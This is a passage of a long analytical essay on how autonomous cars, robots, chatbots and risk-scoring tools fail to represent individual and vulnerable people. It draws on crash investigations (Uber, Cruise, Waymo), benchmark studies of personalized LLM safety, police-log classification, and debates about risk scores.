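Uber relied on the human operator to deal with what the software missed. She was looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. The agency also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight, and listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as a contributing factor. The software's classes were one cause among several, but they removed the protection that should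 have worked before the operator was needed.

### San Francisco, 2023: braking for occupied space

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which filed the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, cautions that the published version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined Exponent's several timelines into one and drew more critical conclusions.

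The Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane had just pulled away from a green light when the woman stepped into the crosswalk ahead, against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car had correctly classified her as a pedestrian and had been tracking her for about half a minute. Its software predicted that she would be clear of its lane by the time it arrived, so it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing the lane.

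The woman cleared the lane, as predicted. Koopman still considers the car's acceleration inconsistent with a California rule that requires drivers to slow down, or take other protective action, when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The rule applies wherever the pedestrian seems to be going. The car did not take this precaution because it had confidently predicted the woman's path.

Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the planner considered only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's route, not whether the woman and the Nissan would hit each other. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Once the Nissan hit her, her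 movement no longer depended on her intent, so a prediction of where she would walk no longer applied.

The software's tracking of her became intermittent, and it last classed her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. According to Koopman, it braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead. Cruise's collision system treated any object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user (a person outside a vehicle), so it did not need to recognise her to treat her as one.

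Uber and Cruise had therefore chosen opposite defaults for objects their software could not identify. Uber's software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were in the way, while Cruise's treated them as possible people. Cruise's cautious default is safer, even though the objects are often not people.

The brake command came a quarter of a second before contact, and the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her. Most of the braking came after the impact, and the car stopped within 1.8 seconds. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed about 21 feet in front of it. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

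### The woman under the car

The car had stopped with the woman underneath it. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again.

After a collision, Cruise's software could make an emergency stop or pull over to the outermost lane, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. The software had an inaccurate position for the woman, registered a frontal impact as a side impact, and started pulling the car over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software didn't classify it as a suitable place to stop. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

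Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software registered this as a malfunction of the car and ended the manoeuvre in response. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

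The software did not know where the pedestrian was. Recognizing her more reliably as a person would not have changed its choice to pull over, because it already responded to every collision with something other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian. According to Cruise's filing, the intermittent classification did not contribute to what the car did next. A rule against driving off with someone under the car depends on where that person is in relation to the car, and it has to work even when the sensors lose sight of them. A person who was beside the car two seconds ago and has just been hit by another vehicle is probably still close by.

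A simpler rule would have protected her: after hitting anything that might be a person, the car stays still until a human has checked. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her, and could see and hear what had happened. Waiting would have blocked a lane, and Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for cars that stalled in traffic, but a blocked lane seems a minor problem after a collision. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without looking.

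Cruise changed the software and issued a recall in November 2023. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, later closed its investigation because the recall addressed how the cars behaved after a collision and Cruise had ceased operations. NHTSA counted five collisions among 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, and three of the five injured someone.

### What people read in one another's movement

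People on foot use far more than a guess about direction to avoid one another. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots at a large European airport for *Walking with Robots* and studied 40 incidents from six hours of video. The robots mostly avoided collisions, but they had difficulty with things that travellers notice at a glance, such as who is with whom and what people are doing in a particular place.

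In one incident, a robot stopped in front of a couple and a mother with her child. All four stopped too, because they couldn't tell whether it was giving way or stuck. After a few seconds they started to walk around it. The robot then set off into the mother's new path, and she had to pull the child along to get past.

Any planner that first predicts where people will go and then chooses its own route can make its prediction wrong, because people change course in response to what the robot does. Pedestrians make small adjustments to each other as they approach. A robot that stops abruptly gives them very little to respond to, and if it then starts moving just as they do, it undoes their adjustment.

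In another incident, a robot headed for the gap between the first two of three people queuing at a café. An occupancy grid represents a gap in a queue and a gap between strangers as the same free floor, which is a case of aliasing. Outside the toilets, a robot drove between a couple and their bags and later stopped in front of the door. Adding each person's predicted path would not have solved either problem, because people queuing or waiting for a companion hardly move.

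Brown and colleagues picked revealing incidents from one airport, so their study can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, and they don't present it as an evaluation of the robots. The delays were short, and the airport considered the robots a success, although cleaners sometimes had to take over the controls. Still, an inconvenience for most people can be a hazard for some. Maria, for example, could lose her balance if she had to sidestep suddenly.

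Brown and colleagues review existing methods for detecting groups from people's positions and the way they face, including one for recognising a queue. They also describe a common failure in which a robot in a crowd freezes because it cannot find a route that keeps far enough from everybody. Stopping is the cautious default again, but in a busy corridor it makes the robot an obstacle. Brown and colleagues propose that robots recognise families, queues and staff, and learn how people use a place at different times of day. Such a robot would be easier to walk around, but it would have to infer more about the people it passes.

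### Private space as an obstacle

Designers can sometimes add a missing social fact to an ordinary map. Suppose Maria is discussing her operation with a doctor in a corridor. A robot with a microphone could overhear them without coming close enough to touch them, so a rule against collisions does not keep their conversation private.

Li, Siva and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, gave each person a privacy region, which is a circle that the robot must not enter. The planner treats these circles in the same way as walls:

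forbidden area = physical obstacles ∪ privacy regions of all the people present

The symbol ∪ means a place is forbidden if it belongs to either set. The radius depends on the kind of room. In the researchers' tests, it was 1.5 metres in an office, 1.25 metres in a common area and 1 metre in a hallway, where people expect others to pass.

When the circles leave no permitted route, the planner tries to draw a closed line that separates the robot from its destination and lies entirely inside the forbidden area. Such a line proves that no route exists, and the robot can display it on a map to explain why it is refusing the command. In 450 simulated trials with small groups of people in random positions, the planner found a permitted route 425 times and proved that there was none in the other 25, 19 of which were in the hallway.

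The method works because the rule is about where the robot may go, unlike the rule against passing unsteady people at speed. But the planner treats the edge of a conversation like a wall and won't cross it even with an urgent delivery, and a hospital might want to distinguish between the two. The displayed line at least lets staff see which kind of obstacle is in the way and decide what to do.

The tested version protects privacy only weakly. The simulated robot's microphone could detect voices up to five metres away, so it could hear people from well outside a 1.5-metre circle. The researchers chose the radii to test the method and say that finding suitable ones needs further study. The planner also treats people as stationary. If a conversation starts in the corridor after the robot has set off, it may be too late to refuse. And the robot has to locate people to avoid them, which Li and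 colleagues acknowledge could itself be a privacy risk.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

One of these crashes involved a prototype from 2018, and the other involved a company that has since closed. Waymo, the largest operator covered here, has a much better record. In its own analysis of 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. It counted 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers.

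An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, reported in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), offers some independent support. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four areas, the cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, although their rate in Austin was higher.

For a city deciding whether to allow the cars, these large differences matter more than any single crash. Human drivers also act on an incomplete picture of the road, especially when they are looking at a phone. Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people on these streets than human drivers would be expected to, despite whatever the cars' representation leaves out.

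A fall in total crashes can still hide a rise in a rare kind. Suppose that 90 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes were ordinary, and that in the other three another vehicle had just knocked the person down. A fleet with one ordinary crash and six of the rare kind would also have a total of seven. Its pedestrian crashes would be down by the same 93 percent, but twice as many as expected would resemble the one in San Francisco. Nothing in Waymo's figures suggests that this has happened, but the total alone could not show it. Nor could the total show a rise in crashes involving a small group of people, such as children outside a school.

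Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. If a type of crash happens at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

This probability falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So 271.3 million miles without a particular type of crash would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 500 million miles a year could have five such crashes a year without contradicting that record. Engineers will learn more about how a car behaves with someone underneath it by staging that situation with a dummy than by waiting for the fleet to drive more miles.

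The record also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. The comparison excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Finally, the comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. This is fair because police records for human drivers also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so counting them for Waymo alone would make its cars look worse than they are. But if a car passes close to Maria and she steps back in alarm and falls, the figures leave out her injury, whether a person or a computer was driving.

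## Vulnerability: who is harmed more by the same action

A near miss that would only annoy a runner could put Maria back in hospital. A person is vulnerable when their condition or situation makes them more susceptible to harm. If a planner does not represent vulnerability, it can protect the people an action would hurt most only by being equally careful with everyone.

### Vulnerable to whom, and to what

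In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that our special duties to children, patients and others come from how much their interests depend on what we do. In his account, a person is vulnerable to a particular agent with respect to a particular interest. Maria is vulnerable to the delivery robot with respect to her balance, and to the clinic's booking system with respect to her treatment. A field in the robot's data that marked her as "vulnerable" would therefore be of limited use, because it would not specify that the robot should avoid making her sidestep.

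Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sorted vulnerability by its source in their collection *Vulnerability* (2014). Inherent vulnerability comes from having a human body and human needs, and varies with age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, which may be brief, like a wet floor, or lasting, like poverty. Some situational vulnerability is pathogenic, meaning that a bad relationship or institution produces it, or that an attempt to help makes things worse. For example, if the hospital's robots stopped for everyone with a stick and blocked the corridor, a rule meant to protect Maria's balance might tire her by making her stand for several minutes with nowhere to sit.

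Designers can often detect situational vulnerability without knowing anything about the individual. A wet floor is slippery for everyone who crosses it, and a school has known opening hours. Inherent vulnerability is harder to detect, because much of the evidence is medical and people may not want a machine to have it.

### Why a risk estimate is not enough

Risk also depends on exposure, which is how often a person encounters the hazard:

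expected falls = number of close passes × chance of a fall per pass

Suppose that when the robot passes quickly, Maria falls 2 percent of the time and a hospital porter falls 0.01 percent of the time. Maria meets the robot once a day and the porter meets it 200 times, so each can expect 0.02 falls a day, although Maria is 200 times as vulnerable to each pass. The robot can remove Maria's risk by slowing down once a day, but for the porter it would have to slow down 200 times, so the hospital might do better to send the robot by another route. An estimate that combines exposure and vulnerability in one number does not show which remedy to choose.

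Group membership is only a proxy for vulnerability. A robot that slowed down only for people over seventy would delay many who walk as steadily as people of fifty, and it would not slow down for a thirty-year-old in her first week on crutches. Age is a better guide with young children, since nearly all of them are worse than adults at judging traffic.

### A child in a gap between cars

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then turned left. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last car, went round the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She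 fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, adds that many people speed in school zones, which Waymo's cars do not.

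Waymo's comparison starts from the moment the girl came into view. The federal regulator's investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), also covers whether the car had been cautious enough before then, so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

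A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter. Under steady braking,

v² = u² − 2ad

where u is the speed at which braking starts, v is the speed at impact, a is the deceleration and d is the distance over which the car brakes. Waymo's figures give a value for 2ad of at least 17² − 6², or 253 in miles per hour squared. With the same braking over the same distance, a car could have stopped in time from any speed up to the square root of 253, which is about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the Waymo would therefore have stopped just short of the girl. The calculation leaves out how far she would have moved in the meantime, and it relies on Waymo's own figures, so it cannot settle what would have happened. It does suggest that a small reduction in speed can matter as much as quick reactions. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 takes less than two extra seconds per hundred metres.

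To slow down in advance, the car needed to represent the school, the time of day and what the queue was likely to contain, but it needed no information about this particular girl. On an occupancy grid, cars waiting outside a school look the same as cars waiting at any other junction, although at 8:30 any of them may be about to let out a child. A planner could respond to this situational vulnerability with a cautious default that applies only on certain streets at certain hours.

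Waymo's account doesn't make clear whether the car had already slowed down for the school. It may have, since 17 mph is well under the limit of 25. The police told Axios that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. That matters in deciding fault, but it is a weak defence of the car's speed, since children are vulnerable partly because they tend to make such mistakes. The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause.

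### A yes-or-no question about a school bus

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Drivers who see these signals must stop, so they do not have to work out whether a child is about to cross. Responding to the signals should be easier for software than guessing what is behind an SUV, because they mark the danger.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and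 the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied. None of the vehicles hit anyone.

The NTSB has not explained the worker's answer. A "no" might mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the worker could not see them on the video. The car should behave differently in these cases, but the answer does not distinguish them. The question therefore added more aliasing in the step meant to correct the car's mistakes.

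The question also limited what the worker could add. A person watching the video might have noticed children on the kerb, or wanted to say they were unsure, but could convey neither with a yes or no about the bus. The worker could correct the software's classification of the vehicle but could not, in that exchange, tell it about the people the signals were there to protect.

A wrong "no" is also far more serious than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children who may step into the road, whereas a wrong "yes" only causes a short wait. Suppose an unnecessary wait lasts 30 seconds, and passing a bus while children board is as bad as ten hours of waiting. The car should then drive on only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 in 1,200. If it initially treats active and inactive signals as equally likely, it should rely on one worker's "no" only if workers wrongly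 answer "no" for fewer than about 1 in 1,200 buses with active signals. Letting workers answer "cannot tell" would help, provided the car then stayed where it was. So would requiring a second opinion before the car acted on any "no".

### The recall and what came after it

The Austin incident was one of a series, and a group of earlier incidents had a different cause, which Waymo explained to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, some cars that were stopping for a school bus, or had already stopped, calculated that they might be in its way and drove on.

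In these cases, the software recognised the school bus but grouped it with other vehicles that a car should not obstruct. Moving out of the way helps an ordinary bus keep going. But cars have to wait for a school bus with its stop arm out because children may be crossing, and a car that moves out of the bus's way drives into the area where they may be.

Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled the software in December. The new version no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. Waymo had counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. The correction would not necessarily have helped on 12 January, because it applies to a bus with active signals, and the remote worker had just told the car that the signals were not active.

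Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's school district had recorded 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the correction. Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to drive at all during school pick-up and drop-off hours, which would be the simplest form of the cautious default. It would protect children from this fault completely, but riders would have to travel some other way at those hours, possibly with a human driver who also passes school buses. Riggs, who looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that they differ and that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them.

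In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the correction. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street.

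"Most" is hard to interpret because the agency is keeping the number of incidents confidential. The original fault affected the fleet for about two months, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, and the period since then is several times longer. If there were ten incidents in those two months and fifteen in the next ten months, most would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. The later incidents show that the correction did not end the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The query had produced no findings when it opened, and it could lead to a new recall.

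### Children, wheelchairs and the limits of a standard body

A planner cannot take extra care with a child its sensors have missed. In a study first released in 2023, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on thousands of street images. On average, the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, which probably explains part of the gap.

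A car has many chances to detect someone, because its cameras take several images a second. But the misses are probably not independent, since a child who is small in one image is just as small in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed her in 40 percent of images would miss her in five in a row only 1 percent of the time. The study tested research models on ordinary camera images, whereas Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, and the company says its car in Santa Monica detected the girl at once. The study is better evidence of a weakness that engineers should test for than of how often current driverless cars miss children.

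More training data can strengthen a model's wrong assumption about wheelchair users. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has described testing several models for guiding vehicles through junctions, using the example of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In simulation, every model chose to drive into her. After the developers trained the models on more examples of people in wheelchairs, the models made the same choice with greater confidence. Most people in wheelchairs travel in the direction they are facing, so the additional examples had presumably taught the models to expect her to move out of the way. This is an anecdote from the late 2010s, but it illustrates a general problem. A model that has learned how wheelchair users typically move idealises, in O'Neill's sense, whenever it applies that pattern to someone who moves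 differently.

In factories where people work next to robot arms, engineers have to allow for contact, so they follow limits on how hard an arm may press against a person. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that is now part of the main safety standard for industrial robots, sets these limits separately for each region of the body. The maximum force for sustained contact is 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the chest and 220 on the thigh. (A one-kilogram weight presses down with about 10 newtons.) The limits on pressure come from experiments in which healthy adults reported when the pressure began to hurt.

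This standard is unusual among engineering standards in representing vulnerability directly. An engineer can work out which part of the body a robot arm is likely to touch and set its speed and force to suit. But the standard leaves out differences between people. An arm 1.2 metres above the floor would touch an adult's chest but a nine-year-old's face, where the limit is less than half as high. This hardly matters in a factory, where there are no children, but it would in a shop or a hospital. The limits for a healthy adult's pelvis may also be wrong for Maria's hip.

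### The same advice for different people

Conversations can hurt people too. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot how to strengthen her legs. It suggests deep squats and a long daily walk, which is reasonable advice for most people who ask but may be dangerous soon after a hip operation. If she has not mentioned the operation, the chatbot cannot distinguish her from anyone else with the same question.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading models of the time, questions on eight health and personal finance themes, such as debt and buying a home. The questions contained no details about the user. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability.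 Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated each answer once for a generic user and once for a person with a particular profile. The approximate ratings were:

| Who receives the answer | Safety rating |
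|---|---|
| Generic user | 5 |
| User with low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
| User with medium vulnerability | 5 for finance, 4 for health |
| User with high vulnerability | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The pattern was the same for all three chatbots and in both domains.

An average can hide this difference. Suppose that 80 percent of the people who ask a health question have low vulnerability and receive answers rated 5.5, 15 percent have medium vulnerability and receive answers rated 4, and 5 percent have high vulnerability and receive answers rated 3. The average is 5.15, which counts as safe, although one person in twenty, or 50,000 in a million, has received unsafe advice.

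The exact ratings may be inaccurate, because Kempermann and colleagues refined their instructions to the rating model by hand but did not systematically check its ratings against those of human experts. The model might also lower its rating because a client's debts and illnesses sound alarming, regardless of what the answer contains. However, profiles of users with low vulnerability did not lower the ratings, which is some evidence against this.

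People often tell a chatbot something about themselves, so the team ran a second experiment with one, three or five personal details in the question. One version used the details that regular chatbot users said they were most likely to mention, and the other used those that the professionals considered most important for safe advice. Neither version fully closed the gap between the two kinds of rating. Even a user who gave the chatbot the details the professionals considered most important could receive an answer that was less safe for her than it would seem to an outsider.

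In *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), Wu, Sun and colleagues tested six leading models on their PENGUIN benchmark, which has 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas of life, with and without the user's background. Adding the background raised safety scores by 43.2 percent. The team also built an agent that decides which details to ask for before it answers. It asked 2.7 questions on average and improved safety scores by up to 31.6 percent over models without it. The user's answers could help someone exploit them, which is a reason to ask only for what the advice requires.

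A model may have information about a person and still fail to use it. U-SafeBench, a benchmark that Yeonjun In and colleagues released in 2025, gives a model a profile of the user and then a request that could be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. The widely used models they tested often failed to act safely for the user in the profile, though they did better when told to reason step by step about the user's situation. Maria's problem with the leg exercises is different because she never mentioned her operation, so better reasoning would help only if it led the chatbot to ask.

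All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at noticing when they should ask and at using what they learn.

### Searching police records for vulnerability

When an agency cannot ask someone directly, it may look for signs of vulnerability in its records. British police control rooms flag incidents for concerns such as mental ill health, and staff write a log as events unfold. Officers estimate that 40 to 75 percent of their work involves vulnerable people, according to the Vulnerability & Policing Futures Research Centre's *Using AI to estimate how often UK police encounter vulnerable people* (2026). Figures from police data tend to be lower.

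Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, sought a better estimate from 2,977 logs from one British police force. They used a language model to search for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The model had to quote any evidence in the text, then rate its strength. Because a model's answer can change between runs, the researchers ran it five times on each passage. One reviewer checked 250 passages, and the researchers used the resulting error rates to correct the totals.

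| Incidents with some evidence of | Model's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% |

The model found evidence of homelessness in 290 incidents, while the corrected total is about 87. If the correction is right, at least 200 of the 290, or about seven in ten, were mistakes. The model tended to count anyone away from home as homeless, such as a person staying in a hotel or hospital.

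The errors follow regular patterns, so the researchers could correct the totals, but the correction does not identify which incidents the model got wrong. Relins and Birks therefore argue strongly against using such labels to flag or prioritise individual cases. The model was small because the sensitive data could not leave a secure system, and a larger one might make fewer mistakes. However, *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2025) had already reported the same tendency to over-identify vulnerability in several other models, which were tested on Boston police reports.

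The flags police staff added by hand were also unreliable. Of the 358 incidents flagged for mental ill health, 121 had logs in which the model found no evidence of it. Some of these flags may reflect information from other police systems. More worryingly, 220 of the 361 logs with strong evidence had no flag. Most of these were probably real omissions, since the reviewer agreed with the model on all 57 passages it had labelled as strong evidence of mental ill health. Police contacts told the researchers that busy call handlers use the flags inconsistently, and that a flag is unlikely to change the immediate response.

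Even an accurate flag such as "mental ill health" gives an officer only part of what Goodin's account requires, because it does not specify what the person is vulnerable to. An officer about to restrain someone needs to know different things from an officer about to interview the same person as a witness.

The model's "no evidence" labels were its most reliable. The reviewer agreed with more than 96 percent of them for each of the four indicators. But the label means only that the log contains no evidence, and call handlers write down what seems relevant to the call. If Maria rang to report a stolen bicycle, the call handler would have little reason to record that she is unsteady on her feet. An officer who relied on the log might then ask her to come to a police station with a flight of steps at the entrance.

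## Individual circumstances: people as risk scores

A police log records some details of a particular day, even if it omits Maria's balance. A risk score replaces those details with one number, and Maria has the same number as people whose lives may be nothing like hers.

### Two rounds of merging

Scoring software groups people twice. It gives everyone with the same recorded features the same risk estimate, then puts everyone with similar estimates in the same band.

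The Douglas County Decision Aide is a Colorado county's counterpart to the Allegheny screening tool. It used 460 items of administrative data to estimate a child's chance of removal from home within two years, and converted the estimate to a score from 1 to 20 (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). At the time of the study, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and children with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance.

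Of 100 children with the top score, about 65 would still be at home two years later. Staff who had only the score could not tell them apart from the other 35.

Some information is lost when staff fill in a form, before any calculation starts. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examined a risk assessment that more than 30 American states have adopted, and compared its scores with the notes of the caseworkers who completed it. The scores often did not match what the notes said about the family's risk.

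A score can still support rules about groups, but not rules with exceptions for personal reasons. A county can check, for example, that fewer than 5 percent of the children in its low score bands later leave home. But the Public Safety Assessment omits the reason for a missed court date, so a judge who relied only on it could follow the rule "never count a missed date against someone who was in hospital" only by ignoring missed dates for everyone.

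### What it means to treat someone as an individual

People who object to scores often say that everyone has a right to be treated as an individual. The usual reply is that every judgment generalises, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Nobody could treat people as individuals if that meant never generalising. Even a surgeon who examines a patient's hip for an hour relies on what happened to other patients with similar hips.

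In 2011, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a more practical standard: a decision-maker treats someone as an individual by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. A call screener fails this standard by ignoring an accurate score or by relying on the score alone. How much more the screener must find out depends on what counts as reasonably available. The county could learn that Maria looks after her grandson on weekdays by phoning her, which takes little effort compared with an investigation.

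Benjamin Eidelson, a philosopher and legal scholar, thinks the complaint is about respect for people's choices. He asks decision-makers to give reasonable weight to the ways a person has shaped her own life, and not to belittle her ability to make such choices when judging her. Suppose a father's risk score rises because he grew up in foster care. That fact may improve the prediction, but he did not choose it, and he may have worked for years to give his children a different start. Agencies keep good records of how they handled his case as a child, but hardly any of what he has done since.

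Lippert-Rasmussen's standard is easier to apply, because a county can list the information it could have obtained but didn't. Eidelson's account better explains why the father might resent even an accurate score. Neither implies that he has a right to a human judge, and a human judge might do worse by both standards.

### People often predict less well than formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in almost all of them, and later studies have mostly had similar results. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the clinicians were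 substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent.

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview with the person. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas an interviewer may be tired or attach too much importance to a vivid detail.

The potential gains from risk scores are large. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City arrest records to compare judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. They estimated that basing release decisions on the model could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 percent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These figures come from simulations, since nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released, but the researchers took care over that problem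 and the gap between the model and the judges is wide. A county that refused to use scores because every family is different might investigate more families needlessly and protect fewer children.

Meehl also described the best case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that experts see too many such exceptions. Suppose 1,000 cases include 10 real exceptions. An expert who recognises 9 of them, but also sees an exception in a tenth of the 990 ordinary cases, overrules the formula 108 times and is wrong 99 times.

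An agency could reduce such mistakes by letting staff overrule a score on the basis of a specific, verifiable fact, such as a hospital stay on the day of a hearing, but not on a general impression. That would keep much of the formula's accuracy while letting individual circumstances affect some decisions.

A formula can predict more accurately than people do and still predict badly. In a project that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams used thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 families to predict how the children's lives would turn out at fifteen. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and about a twentieth in outcomes such as eviction, and were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Most of what happened to these children could not be predicted from the data, so a family with a high score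 has good reason to say the score may be wrong about them.

### How merging makes group membership matter

A score can be right on average and still affect groups differently. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) models what happens when an organisation uses a simplified score to rank applicants for rationed benefits, such as college places, jobs or loans.

Suppose an organisation puts 200 applicants in a single cell, meaning that it gives them all the same score. Half come from an advantaged group and half from a disadvantaged group:

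| Group | Worth 1.0 | Worth 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 80 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Disadvantaged | 40 | 60 | 0.7 |
| Everyone in the cell | 120 | 80 | 0.8 |

"Worth" here means only how well the applicant would do in the place. Group membership doesn't affect it, since a strong applicant is worth 1.0 in either group. Anyone who could see each applicant's worth would have no reason to ask about groups. But the organisation sees 200 people with the same score of 0.8. Merging them has made group membership predictive, because knowing an applicant's group would improve the organisation's guess to 0.9 or 0.7.

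Suppose there are 100 places. The organisation could rank the applicants in several ways, with a lottery wherever they tie:

| How the organisation ranks applicants | Average worth of those admitted | Number from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 together | 0.80 | 50 |
| By group | 0.90 | 0 |
| The 40 strong disadvantaged applicants first, then everyone else | 0.85 | 62.5 on average |
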